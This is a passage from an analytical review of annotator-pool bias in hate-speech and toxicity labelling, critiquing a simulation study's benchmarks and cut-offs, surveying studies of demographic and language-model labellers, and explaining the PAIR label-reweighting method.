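MCB depends on which proportion counts as correct. In the corrected paper, this benchmark is the original proportion p, but in the preprint it is the share the balanced pool flagged. The preprint is not entirely clear, though, because Eckman and colleagues call the balanced pool's labels their gold standard but also use the symbol p for this benchmark, and elsewhere "Gold Dataset" seems to mean the original labels.

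We can at least rule out a third possibility, that they tested each classifier against its own pool's labels. In that case, a classifier trained on a skewed pool's labels would have had a low MCB for offensive language, but its MCB was high.

An invented set of 100 tweets with 12 labels each can show how much the benchmark matters. Twenty tweets have no hate-speech flags, 18 have one, 14 have two, 10 have three and seven have four. There are four tweets at each count from five to eleven flags, and three tweets have all twelve. This set has the same median and quartiles as the real hate-speech data, and nearly the same mean (30.3% instead of 30.1%). The table shows how many percentage points each pool's expected flagged share would be from the two benchmarks.

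| Pool | From original p, β = 0.15 | From balanced pool, β = 0.15 | From original p, β = 0.30 | From balanced pool, β = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | +1.7 | 0 | +4.9 | 0 |
| Two-to-one | −2.4 | −4.2 | −2.7 | −7.5 |
| Three-to-one | −4.5 | −6.3 | −6.4 | −11.3 |

If the benchmark is the original p, the cut-offs push the balanced pool's expected share too high, and at β = 0.30 it is further off than the two-to-one pool's. This could explain only part of the odd result, because Eckman and colleagues found the balanced pool worst for β between 0.10 and 0.20, and at β = 0.15 its expected share is still the closest to p of the three in the table. At 0.10 and 0.15, no set of tweets with the published quartiles would put the three-to-one pool's expected share closer to p than the balanced pool's. If the benchmark is the balanced pool, the cut-offs give the skewed pools no advantage.

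The two papers do not specify which benchmark the researchers used, and the cut-off explanation depends on it. The code could show which one it was. The Social Data Science + AI Lab (SODA) lists a public repository for the study, called PAIR, on its GitHub page.

Another check is to reverse the skew. In a footnote to the preprint, Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that over-representing type B would have caused the opposite problem for offensive language. In the invented hate-speech set, a pool with three type B annotators for every type A would be 8.0 points above p at β = 0.15, while the usual pool, with three type A for every type B, is 4.5 points below it. The two pools are equally skewed, so the difference between 8.0 and 4.5 comes from the cut-offs.

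### Chance

Eckman and colleagues drew the labels for each pool only once. They list this as a limitation, explaining that a more traditional study would create several versions of each dataset but that they lacked the computing power to do so.

The random choice of which labels to delete probably matters little for the average score. The balanced and adjusted pools share all their type A labels and differ only in which three type B labels remained after the random deletion. Over 2,000 training tweets, that difference would typically change the flagged share by about 0.2 percentage points. Unless the gap in MCB was tiny, the deletion can't explain why the adjusted pool did better than the balanced one.

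The division into training and test tweets could matter more. With 2,000 tweets in one part and 500 in the other, the average proportion of hate-speech flags would typically differ between them by about 1.5 points by chance. The classifier can correct for some of this because it takes the test tweets as input. But if a 2-point upward error remained in every classifier's scores, the balanced pool in the table would be 3.7 points too high at β = 0.15, the two-to-one pool 0.4 points too low and the three-to-one pool 2.5 points too low, so the balanced pool would look worst. The same error would affect the adjusted pool just as much, however, so it cannot explain the gap between those two pools either.

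Variation between training runs is a more likely cause of that gap. MCB ignores the direction of an error, so averaging it over several runs makes unstable training look like bias. If one classifier's average score is 3 points too high and another's is 3 points too low, their average MCB is 3 points even though their errors cancel out. Reporting signed errors would show whether a pool's classifiers consistently erred in the same direction or varied from run to run.

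Eckman and colleagues trained five classifiers on one set of labels for each setting. Drawing five sets of labels and training one classifier on each would take the same amount of training and would capture random variation in both the labels and the classifiers.

### The base rate

Rarity probably doesn't explain the odd hate-speech result. Combining the five layouts reported by Kern and colleagues shows that the true share of hate-speech labels is about 30%, not 16.7%.

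That means about 7,200 of the 24,000 training examples had positive labels, so positive labels were not scarce. But half the tweets had no more than two hate-speech flags out of 12, and the cut-offs affect these tweets whatever the overall share of positive labels is. A narrower version of the explanation may therefore still hold, in which the problem is that so many proportions are close to 0.

A researcher could use the offensive-language data to test whether the balanced pool looked worst because of the lower base rate or because of the cluster of proportions near 0. Removing most of the tweets that almost no one flagged, and many that most people flagged, would leave a smaller set with a flagged share of 30% and few proportions near 0. If the balanced pool still looked worst in that set, the lower base rate would be a plausible cause. Otherwise, the cluster near 0 would be the better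 explanation.

### The contested tweets

The rerun on contested tweets can't separate these explanations, and it left far fewer tweets to train and test on.

If Eckman and colleagues divided these tweets in the same proportions as before, they tested the classifiers on about 45 tweets for offensive language and 60 for hate speech. Classifying one tweet differently would then change accuracy by about two percentage points. Having 12 labels per tweet doesn't help much, because the classifier gives each tweet only one score. With so few tweets, small differences in F1 could easily be due to chance.

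The F1 scores also give reason to doubt that the classifiers learned the shift. In a three-to-one pool with β at 0.30, the expected proportions for these tweets are 0.27, 0.35 and 0.43. A fully trained classifier would score them all below 0.5 and flag nothing, so its F1 would be 0, but the chart for offensive language starts at 0.25. Training may have stopped too early, which could also explain the small MCB. Alternatively, Eckman and colleagues, who do not state which version of F1 they used, may have used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "offensive" and "not offensive". A classifier that flags nothing still gets a macro F1 of about 0.33 when half the tweets are offensive.

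A better test would train on all kinds of tweets and examine the contested ones separately. Dividing the 3,000 tweets into six parts and using each part in turn as the test set would give a test score for each of the 267 or 360 contested tweets, while leaving the classifiers enough examples to learn from.

### The rise in ACB

Eckman and colleagues suggest that ACB rises because a larger β pushes the label proportions towards 0 and 1. This is correct for each type of annotator separately, since type A's probabilities move towards 0 and type B's towards 1, but mixing both types in one pool pulls the proportions towards the middle. Suppose one of 12 annotators flagged a tweet, so p is 0.08. With β at 0.30, type A's probability is 0 and type B's is 0.38, so the expected proportion in the balanced pool is 0.19.

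ACB should therefore rise whichever benchmark is used. If the benchmark is the original p, a classifier that learns the balanced pool's proportions perfectly will still differ from p on tweets where p is near 0 or 1. Based on the published quartiles, I estimate that this adds at least 4 points to the average error at β = 0.30. If the benchmark is the balanced pool's labels, the extra error comes from randomness. A tweet that everyone originally flagged would get all 12 flags at β = 0. At β = 0.30 it gets about 10 on average, but the number varies from draw to draw, so even a classifier that predicts the average proportion exactly would typically be off by about 0.08.

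Eckman and colleagues conclude that ACB may not separate confidence from calibration and that researchers should read it alongside MCB. Reading the two together is sensible, but the more likely problem is that, as β increased, the simulation changed what the population thinks of each tweet or made the benchmark noisier, neither of which is a fault in the classifier.

### Annotators with individual tendencies

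Eckman and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulation has only two types of annotator, and that annotators within a type behave much the same way. The simulation doesn't model individual annotators. It draws each label separately at random, so no one is consistently strict or lenient from one tweet to the next.

Real annotators do have lasting tendencies, and these make a small pool less predictable. Suppose people's flag rates on the same texts typically differ from the average by 15 percentage points. A pool of 40 people chosen at random would typically be about 2.4 points too high or too low by chance, however many texts each person labelled. In the simulation, by contrast, extra labels reduce chance variation as much as extra people do.

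Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, show how to add such tendencies in stages. They designed a statistical test of whether a language model can replace one human annotator without making a group's labels much less consistent, and tried it on simulated annotators. In the simplest version, every item has a correct label. Each annotator gives that label with a fixed probability and otherwise picks one at random, with common labels more likely. They generated many datasets for each combination of human and model error. With 200 items, the test accepted 98% of models that were more accurate than the humans and fewer than 5% of less accurate ones.

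They then changed the assumptions to see whether the results held. When they gave each annotator a personal bias towards certain labels, their test still did better than two existing ones. Results barely changed when each annotator labelled only a few items. When the humans and the model shared a bias, the test still accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate models, but Omar and colleagues consider shared bias a limitation of any test that relies on human labels.

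Personal biases in different directions tend to cancel out in a large pool, but a shared bias, like that of a skewed pool, does not. When Omar and colleagues simulated two groups with different perspectives, a model that followed the larger group usually passed the test, while one that followed the smaller group rarely passed if the larger group dominated the pool. If the smaller group were the majority of the target population, the test would favour the wrong model.

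### Differences that depend on content

Using the same β for every tweet leaves out errors that occur mainly on one kind of text. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that real biases may depend on context and that they did not examine fairness across subgroups.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated the damage that such errors can do. They invented 10,000 patient records for a study of whether a new drug causes more side effects than an older one. The true effect, measured in log-odds, was 1.0. Three simulated annotators then read the records and marked which patients had side effects:

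| Annotator | Errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reverses 15% of all labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| 2 | Misses 25% of side effects with the new drug and 1% with the old | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| 3 | Misses 3% of side effects with the new drug and 30% with the old | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gave the estimate closest to the truth. Annotators 2 and 3 were almost equally accurate, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous.

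In this simulation, about 50% of patients on the new drug have side effects, compared with about 30% on the old one. Annotator 2 records side effects in about 38% of patients on the new drug and 30% on the old one, which shrinks the gap from 20 points to 8. Annotator 3 records about 49% and 21%, which widens it to more than 27 points.

Suppose a researcher wants to compare the amount of abuse on two forums. If the annotator pool lowers the flagged share by 10 points on both, the comparison is still right. But if the annotators miss a quarter of the offensive posts on one forum because they don't understand its slang, the comparison is wrong, even though most of the labels are correct. Apart from the cut-offs, Eckman and colleagues' design can produce only the first kind of error, an equal shift on both forums.

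Yang and Wang also found large differences with real texts. They had eight language models score essays from a published trial of a reading programme. The estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the model, while the original human scores gave 0.44. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the closest estimate.

### Shifting log-odds instead of probabilities

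One way to avoid the cut-offs is to shift the log-odds, as in the Rasch model. The researcher converts p to log-odds, subtracts a fixed amount for type A, adds it for type B, and converts the results back to probabilities, which always stay between 0 and 1. A shift of 0.85 in each direction matches a β of 0.2 for a text at 50%:

| Original p | Type A | Type B | Balanced pool | Three-to-one pool |
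|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 20.6% | 12.6% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 29.9% | 70.1% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| 90% | 79.4% | 95.5% | 87.4% | 83.4% |

The balanced pool still drifts towards the middle. At p = 0.1, adding 0.85 raises the probability by 10.6 percentage points, but subtracting 0.85 lowers it by only 5.5, so the average rises to about 0.126. The cut-off rule would raise the average to 0.15, which is about twice as much drift.

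Using log-odds therefore does not solve the benchmark problem by itself. The researcher can either recompute the benchmark, so that 12.6% becomes the correct proportion for this text in the simulated population, or choose a lower starting point. Starting at 7.8% and shifting the log-odds by 0.85 in each direction gives an average of 10%.

Tweets that no annotator flagged need separate treatment, because a probability of 0 has no log-odds. Other people in the population might still flag them. If 5% of people would flag a tweet, there is a 54% chance that none of 12 annotators will. A simple remedy is to add half a flag and half a non-flag to every tweet's count, which turns 0 out of 12 into 3.8%.

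### A better design

A simulation that avoided these problems could follow these steps:

1. Create the target population before the pools. Give each text a level of offensiveness and each simulated person a sensitivity, then calculate what share of the population would flag each text. Use this share as the benchmark for every pool.
2. Give each annotator an individual sensitivity that stays the same across a batch of, say, 50 texts. If the average type A and type B person are 1.7 apart in log-odds, and people within each type vary with a standard deviation of 1, a random type A person will be more sensitive than a random type B person about 11% of the time.
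3. Let the difference between the types depend on content. Type A could flag prejudice less but swearing more, like the conservative participants in Sap and colleagues' study. Include a version in which these differences cancel out in the total.
4. Repeat the simulation with flagged shares of 5%, 15%, 30% and 50%, by making all the texts more or less offensive.
5. Include a shift of 0, so that the two types are identical. Any remaining difference between pools must come from chance, the number of labels or the copying of labels. The smallest β that Eckman and colleagues used was 0.05, so they had no such comparison. Also include a pool with too many type B annotators.
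6. Draw new annotators, new labels and a new division into training and test texts for each repetition. Within a repetition, use the same division for every pool, so that an unusual test set affects them all.
7. Report the average error with its sign, both overall and for each kind of text, alongside ACB and the decisions at the chosen threshold.

This design has four pools, four flagged shares, three shift sizes, two content patterns and ten repetitions, so it would require 960 classifiers, four times as many as Eckman and colleagues trained for their main simulation. A researcher with less computing power could simulate the labels first, which takes seconds, and then train classifiers only for the settings where the pools differ most.

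## Testing the effect with real annotators

To test the effect with real annotators, a researcher has to find groups that may differ, collect their labels for the same texts, and see whether classifiers trained on each group's labels differ too.

### The grid of training and test labels

The usual test starts with texts that every annotator group has labelled. The researcher trains one classifier on each group's labels, then scores every classifier against every group's labels for texts held back from training. The scores form a grid, with a row for each group's training labels and a column for each group's test labels.

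Posts A to E from the earlier example show how such a grid can look. Most of the balanced pool flags C, D and E, while most of the less sensitive pool flags only D and E. Suppose each classifier reproduces the majority of its own pool exactly:

| Training labels | F1, balanced pool's test labels | F1, less sensitive pool's test labels | Recall, balanced | Recall, less sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
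| Balanced pool | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| Less sensitive pool | 0.80 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

Each classifier has its best F1 on its own pool's labels, so the high scores lie on the grid's diagonal. Wich, Widmer and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Annotator Bias in Abusive Language Datasets*, read such a diagonal as a sign of a group with a coherent perspective that other groups don't share. Recall drops in only one cell, where the classifier from the less sensitive pool misses post C. AUC would be 1 in all four cells, because both classifiers rank the posts the same way. Depending on the measure, the same difference in sensitivity can look like a clash of perspectives, a single weak score or no difference.

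Real grids often show other patterns. If one classifier does better in every column, its training labels were more useful, perhaps because those annotators were more careful or because they flagged more, which taught it to catch more. If every classifier does worse in one column, that group's test labels are harder to predict, perhaps because its members often disagree.

The grid can't show why the groups differ, because researchers can't assign gender or age at random. It also can't show which group's labels are right, since that depends on the target population. Researchers have mostly reported recall, F1 or AUC rather than average scores, so their results don't translate directly into MCB, the measure that separated the simulated pools most clearly.

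### Women's and men's labels

Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, ran an early version of this test on about 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Ten crowdworkers had rated each comment for toxicity. About 56% of the workers were men and 29% were women, and the rest gave another answer or none.

For each comment that both men and women had rated, the researchers drew ten of the men's ratings at random, with replacement, and averaged them. They did the same with the women's ratings and with a balanced mix. They repeated this to make ten training sets of each kind, then trained a simple classifier, based on counts of words and word pairs, on each of the 30 sets.

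Women's toxicity scores were 0.043 lower than men's on average for the same comment. Binns and colleagues do not state the scale, but even if it ran only from 0 to 1, the gap would be about four percentage points, which corresponds to a β of about 0.02. The classifiers had these levels of recall:

| Training labels | Women's test labels | Men's test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Men's | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Women's | 0.43 | 0.47 |

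Changing the test labels moved recall by 0.04, while changing the training labels moved it by only 0.01. Women gave lower toxicity scores, so training on their labels should have made classifiers flag less and lowered recall, but the 0.01 change was an increase.

The researchers' sampling method may explain some of this. If three women and six men rated a comment, ten draws from the women mostly repeat the same three opinions, which makes the women's averages noisier and harder for a classifier to predict. Women also agreed with each other slightly less than men did (0.468 against 0.494 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Classifiers trained on the balanced mix had the highest recall on all the test sets, as we would expect if drawing from more people reduced the noise.

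Both kinds of classifier that Binns and colleagues tested missed more of the comments that women found toxic (57% to 58%) than of those that men found toxic (53% to 54%). The false positive rate was similar for both sets of test labels. Binns and colleagues suggest that the classifiers could be unfair to women because they produced more false positives when tested on women's labels, but the clear difference in their figures is in false negatives. Women called slightly fewer comments toxic, so a similar false positive rate could still produce a few more false positives in total.

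The classifiers trained on men's labels did differ from those trained on women's. They gave more weight to most of the words most strongly linked to offence, but the difference was too small to change many decisions.

### When one group's labels work better for everyone

In *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators’ Demographic Characteristics*, Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020) repeated the test with a tighter design. They used personal-attack labels from the same Wikipedia project and kept only comments that at least six people from each group had labelled. Each training set used six different people per comment, which removes the problem of repeated draws. For each of four traits, they trained 20 classifiers on each group's labels and 20 on a mix of three people from each group. All the classifiers for a trait learned from the same comments.

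The next table shows average F1 on each group's test labels:

| Test labels | Classifier trained on the same group | Classifier trained on the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.850 | 0.846 |
| Women | 0.859 | 0.855 |
| Native English speakers | 0.814 | 0.768 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.786 | 0.818 |
| Under 30 | 0.853 | 0.858 |
| Over 30 | 0.870 | 0.833 |
| High school or less | 0.885 | 0.839 |
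| More than high school | 0.830 | 0.861 |

Gender made no significant difference (p = 0.83). Al Kuwatly and colleagues suspect that their result differs from that of Binns and colleagues because of the task, since personal attacks may divide men and women less than toxicity does. But in both studies, it hardly mattered whether men or women labeled the training data. In the same personal-attack data, Wich and colleagues found that men and women differed significantly in how often they flagged too much or too little compared with the majority. A statistically significant difference between groups of annotators can therefore have almost no effect on the classifiers.

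The other three traits (first language, age and education) did make a significant difference, but classifiers did not always work best for the group whose labels they were trained on. A classifier trained on native speakers' labels predicted non-native speakers' labels better than one trained on non-native speakers' own labels. Labels from people over 30 and from people with no more than a high-school education had the same advantage over labels from younger and more educated people. If the groups differed only in their standards, a classifier trained on a group's own labels should have predicted them best.

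Native speakers agreed with each other less than non-native speakers did (0.46 against 0.50), so greater consistency can't be the general explanation. Classifiers trained on labels from native speakers or from less educated annotators had higher recall on every test set, with little change in how many harmless comments they flagged. Al Kuwatly and colleagues suggest that native speakers recognise attacks that others miss, but differences in sensitivity could produce the same pattern. The education result fits the earlier finding by Giorgi and colleagues that people with only a high-school degree tended to flag more and people with a PhD less. Comparing each group's flag rate on these comments would help show whether skill or sensitivity explains the higher recall.

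A balanced pool did not always produce the best classifier, even when the test set was also labelled by a balanced pool. On mixed test labels, classifiers trained on labels from both native and non-native speakers had an average F1 of 0.772, compared with 0.816 for those trained on native speakers' labels alone. The higher F1 doesn't show that the second group's scores were better calibrated, because a more sensitive pool can raise F1 by helping a classifier catch more attacks, even if it also pushes the average score too high.

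The p-values come from comparing sets of 20 classifiers all trained on the same comments, so training more classifiers could make even a trivial gap significant. The size of the gap is more informative. On mixed test labels, it was 0.052 for first language, 0.034 for education and 0.020 for age.

### Labels from the groups that posts discuss

Gender and education may have little effect on how someone reads a typical Wikipedia argument, but belonging to a group could matter more when the texts are about that group.

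Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, recruited three pools of Americans aged 18 to 35: people who identified as African American, people who identified as LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who identified as neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 news comments. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans and a third mentioned LGBTQ people.

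Overall, the pools were about equally likely to rate comments as toxic. The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool. If half the LGBTQ pool would call a comment toxic, about 48.9% of the control pool would. The difference between the control and African American pools was smaller and not significant. The control pool was less likely than the African American pool to see threats (an odds ratio of 0.714) but slightly more likely to see insults (1.066). The difference for threats is small in percentage points because threats are rare. If 5% of African American raters would call a comment a threat, about 3.6% of control raters would.

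The pools had similar totals but disagreed about some individual comments. The average ratings of the African American and control pools differed by at least one step on the four-step scale for 12.4% of comments, and those of the LGBTQ and control pools did for 12.5%. These disagreements went in both directions about equally often. About 71% of the comments they disagreed on mentioned one of the identity groups, compared with about half of those on which the pools' averages matched. Some of the disagreements must be due to chance, because each average came from only five people. Comparing two halves of the control pool would show how many.

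The recruitment method may also have reduced the differences. Raters had to answer at least 75% of the screening questions correctly, and the company that supplied them chose those with the highest scores. Goyal and colleagues left ambiguous examples about the two identity groups out of the screening, but the remaining questions could still have favoured people with a similar idea of toxicity.

They then trained a BERT classifier on each pool's labels and calculated AUC on three existing test sets:

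| Test set | Control | LGBTQ | African American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck, a hate-speech test set | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments, the source of the news comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The classifier trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels performed best on two test sets and worst on the third. None of the test labels came from the three pools, so the results can't show whether each classifier learned its own pool's standards. Goyal and colleagues report one classifier per pool, so it is unclear how much of each gap comes from random variation in training. The table also can't show whether one classifier gave lower scores throughout, because AUC doesn't change when all of a classifier's scores shift by the same amount.

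Such a shift could hide large differences in the scores of individual comments. One comment supported LGBT people and objected to calling gay marriage a sin. The classifier trained on the control pool's labels scored it 0.520, while the one trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels scored it 0.115. With a threshold of 0.5, only the first classifier would have flagged it. Goyal and colleagues picked this example from the comments on which the classifiers differed most, so it doesn't show how often such large differences occur.

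In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) report the clearest advantage for a targeted group's labels. Their dataset has 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Of these, 2,520 are machine-generated statements and 4,302 are versions that add surrounding comments written by GPT-4o. Three members of the targeted group (the ingroup) and three other people (the outgroup) rated each post from 1 to 5, and ratings above 3 counted as toxic.

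The ingroup and outgroup labels differed on 27.5% of posts. Outgroup annotators flagged more posts than ingroup annotators overall, especially posts about women, LGBTQ people and Jewish people, but fewer posts about Asian people. If the ingroup is the target population, a pool of outsiders therefore usually flags too many posts, the reverse of the skew in the main simulation. All annotators were asked whether a post would be toxic to the targeted group. Outsiders had to guess at other people's reactions, so their errors may come from guessing badly rather than from being easily offended.

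Suvarna and colleagues trained the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on three versions of the labels and tested it on 669 posts with ingroup labels:

| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
| Outgroup | 72.3% |
| Majority of both groups | 74.9% |
| Ingroup | 75.2% |

The ingroup labels did best, but they beat the outgroup labels by only 2.9 points, or about 19 posts, and the combined labels by 0.3 points, or two posts. If two of these classifiers gave different answers on a fifth of the posts, chance would typically produce a gap of about 1.7 points. The advantage over outgroup labels is therefore suggestive, but the advantage over combined labels is too small to count as evidence.

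The labels differed by 27.5%, but accuracy differed by only 2.9 points. Each side had only three annotators, so many of the disagreements were probably due to chance, and a classifier averages those out over similar posts. The study also didn't test on outgroup labels, so we can't tell whether the model learned the ingroup's perspective from the ingroup labels or whether those labels were simply better, like the native speakers' labels in the Wikipedia data.

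### A large group that the models matched least

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) report apparent evidence against the importance of the pool's make-up. They compared four small language models with annotators from many countries and found that the models resembled the largest group least. They conclude that adding more annotators from a group is not enough to align models with it.

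A model rates each text and assigns a probability to every possible rating. The researchers calculate how far these probabilities are from each annotator's rating, and summarise each annotator by the quartiles of these distances. They build a similar summary for the model, called the "ghost annotator", using only texts on which it chose a rating that no human had chosen. They then find the quarter of annotators whose summaries are most similar to the ghost annotator and count how many come from each group. A group that the model matches about as well as any other should have about 25% of its members in that quarter.

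The largest group was 169 men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. When the researchers built the ghost from any of three other datasets, the figure was between 21% and 22% for these men and 28% to 29% for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. When they built the ghost from the annotators' own dataset, the men were the worst match for only two of the four models.

These gaps are small. In a group of 169, chance typically moves the figure by about three points, so 21% or 22% is not far below 25%. The result was nearly identical across models and datasets, but the same annotators were ranked each time, so the repetitions add little independent evidence. Lai and colleagues found that the real similarity scores differed significantly from randomised ones, but this doesn't test the gap for any particular group.

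Group size also had little chance to matter. The next largest group had 167 people, and the smallest of the ten in the comparison had 123. More importantly, the researchers only gave the models instructions and never trained them on these annotators' labels, so the pool's make-up could not have influenced the models' answers.

The study is still relevant to a forum that asks a language model to rate posts without training it for the task. The model then applies its own standards, so recruiting different annotators changes only the test set. Lai and colleagues suspect that these standards come from the text used to build the models, and that more varied annotators won't change them unless developers also train or adapt the models differently. Training can clearly have an effect, since Suvarna and colleagues trained one of the same four models, a Llama model, and its accuracy on ingroup labels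 rose by almost 11 points.

### The labelling screen

The differences between groups look modest beside the effect of the labelling screen. Kern and colleagues assigned annotators at random to five layouts, with these flagged shares of labels:

| Layout | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| A. Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B. Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
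| C. Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D. Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E. Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators who saw both labels on one screen flagged the least. They may have stopped after choosing one label, or thought harder about how the two differ. In layouts D and E, each label was less common when it came second, perhaps because people were tired after their first pass through the tweets. Kern and colleagues could not determine which of these explanations were correct.

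The largest gap was 7.4 points for offensive language and 6.7 for hate speech. Chance can't easily explain gaps this large. If individual flag rates typically vary by 15 points, two random groups of about 180 people would typically differ by only 1.6 points. For a three-to-one pool to lower the flagged share by 7.4 points, β would have to be about 0.15, so the two types of annotator would be 30 points apart on the same text. By comparison, replacing every man with a woman in the Wikipedia study would have changed the average score by about four points at most, and replacing the control pool with the LGBTQ pool would have changed the share of toxic ratings by about one point.

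A developer could easily mistake the effect of a labeling screen's layout for a difference between annotator pools. Suppose the forum's moderators label posts on a single screen and flag 52%, while crowdworkers hired through a website that asks about hate speech and offensive language separately flag 59%. The crowdworkers seem more sensitive, but the two groups might have given the same answers on the same screen. Giving the crowdworkers' labels less weight could then correct a skew that didn't exist. The layout could also hide a real skew if the less sensitive group used the one that produces more flags.

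The same problem affects comparisons between published datasets, which usually differ in both their annotators and their screen layouts. Researchers can avoid this by using the same layout for every group or, better, by randomly assigning several layouts within each group. Random assignment also shows whether some people react to the layout more than others.

Kern and colleagues trained ten BERT classifiers on each layout's labels and tested them on all five sets of test labels. Classifiers did not do better on labels from their own layout. As in the Wikipedia study of men and women, the choice of test labels generally affected scores more than the choice of training labels, most clearly for AUC. On a test set that combined all the layouts, balanced accuracy for offensive language ranged from 0.772 with training labels from layout A to 0.802 with those from layout C. That three-point range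 is about as large as the gaps between demographic groups in the other studies, although the measures differ.

### One language model in place of a pool

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a classifier when one language model labels its whole training set. They collected German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties and used a language model to find 25,974 that discussed immigration. The task was to identify hostility towards immigrants rather than criticism of immigration policy.

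Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of these comments, judging whether each one referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. One person labelled each of the 3,800 training comments, and at least three labelled each of the 1,200 comments reserved for development and testing. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the open model Qwen3.5 each labelled the full set by answering the same two questions.

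GPT-5.2 flagged 21.8% of the comments and Qwen3.5 flagged 30.6%. Hakimi and colleagues note that GPT-5.2's rate is close to the crowdworkers' 21.7%, but the crowdworkers saw a different mix of comments. The researchers had deliberately given them a larger share of comments that an earlier run of GPT-5.2 had flagged. A rough correction for this suggests that the crowdworkers would have flagged about 17% of the full set, so both models were probably more sensitive.

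The researchers trained four kinds of classifier on each set of labels and tested them against the majority of the crowdworkers:

| Labeller | Training comments | Macro F1 | False positives per false negative (average) | Errors with over 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 3,800 | 0.725–0.740 | 2.13 | 2–14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24,774 | 0.718–0.771 | 2.15 | 11–30% |
| Qwen3.5 | About 24,700 | 0.724–0.748 | 3.23 | 21–39% |

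The comparison between GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 is the most informative, because the comments, questions and training procedure were almost identical. The labeller that flagged more comments produced classifiers that also flagged more, with 148 to 170 false positives on the test set, compared with 111 to 124 for the other labeller's classifiers. This matches the simulation's prediction, but with real labels. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to other projects, because the researchers gave extra weight to the rarer class during training, so the average score no longer tracks the flagged share of labels.

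The language models' labels were good substitutes for the crowdworkers' labels, as measured by macro F1. When trained on the same 3,800 comments, one kind of classifier scored clearly higher with GPT-5.2's labels than with the crowdworkers' (0.760 against 0.726), and the other three scored nearly the same with either. When trained on all of GPT-5.2's labels, three of the four kinds scored higher than they did with the crowdworkers' labels. The same six crowdworkers also labelled the test set, which should have favoured the classifiers trained on their labels. Hakimi and colleagues put the cost of GPT-5.2's labels at about a tenth of the crowdworkers'.

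The classifiers trained on language models' labels were also more confident when they were wrong. A likely reason is that a single labeller applies the same rule to similar comments, so the labels lack the disagreement that would keep the classifier's scores away from 0 and 1. A forum that sends only uncertain cases to moderators would miss more of these errors.

Errors that balanced out overall did not balance out on every topic. On comments about border control, GPT-5.2's flag rate was 49 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers', and Qwen3.5's was 55 points higher. On comments about welfare and economic competition, GPT-5.2's rate was within a point of the crowdworkers', while Qwen3.5's was 16 points higher. Border control was a small topic, so the difference barely affected the overall scores, but a user who often wrote about it would notice.

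The wording of the questions affected the language model's labels, as the layout affected people's. When the researchers replaced the two questions with a single one, the share of comments that GPT-5.2 flagged rose from 21.8% to 30.2%. This 8.4-point change, with the same model and the same comments, is nearly as large as the difference between GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5.

A labeller's tendency to flag comments as toxic can also depend on a single word. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared Claude Haiku 5.5 with crowd labels on 1.25 million news comments. Haiku flagged 22% of them, while the crowd's majority flagged 7.6%. Among comments that the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. A single crowd rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku labelled a friendly recommendation to read an article as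 toxic when it began "I recommend you", but not when it began "I recommend they".

Yue and Vance examined only labels, but a classifier trained on Haiku's labels would probably learn to treat "you" as a sign of abuse. Mixing labels from several language models may not remove this bias, because all seven models that Yue and Vance tested flagged comments containing "you" too often. Raising the threshold for flagging doesn't solve it either. When each model was set to flag only as many comments as the crowd did, non-toxic comments with at least four second-person words were still 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to be flagged as those with none.

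## Correcting a skewed pool

In many countries more women than men answer surveys, so statisticians give each man's answers extra weight so that both sexes count in proportion to the population. Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR) adjusts labels in a similar way, by copying those from underrepresented groups of annotators until each group's share matches its share of the population.

### How PAIR works

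Eckman and colleagues set out the method in these steps:

1. Sort the annotators into groups, using traits whose distribution in the target population is known.
2. Divide each group's share of the population by its share of the pool. The result is the group's weight.
3. Multiply all the weights by the same number, if necessary. Only the ratio between weights matters, so this changes the size of the dataset and leaves the mix alone.
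4. Round each weight to a whole number.
5. Copy each label until it appears that many times.

For the two-to-one pool in the simulation, which has six type A labels and three type B labels per tweet, the calculation is:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels per tweet | 6 | 3 |
| Share of the pool | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Share of the population | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Weight | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Weight multiplied by 4/3 | 1 | 2 |
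| Labels per tweet after copying | 6 | 6 |

If type A annotators flag "Whatever you say, boss" 40% of the time and type B annotators 80%, the two-to-one pool flags it 53% of the time on average. After copying, the expected share is 60%, the same as in the population.
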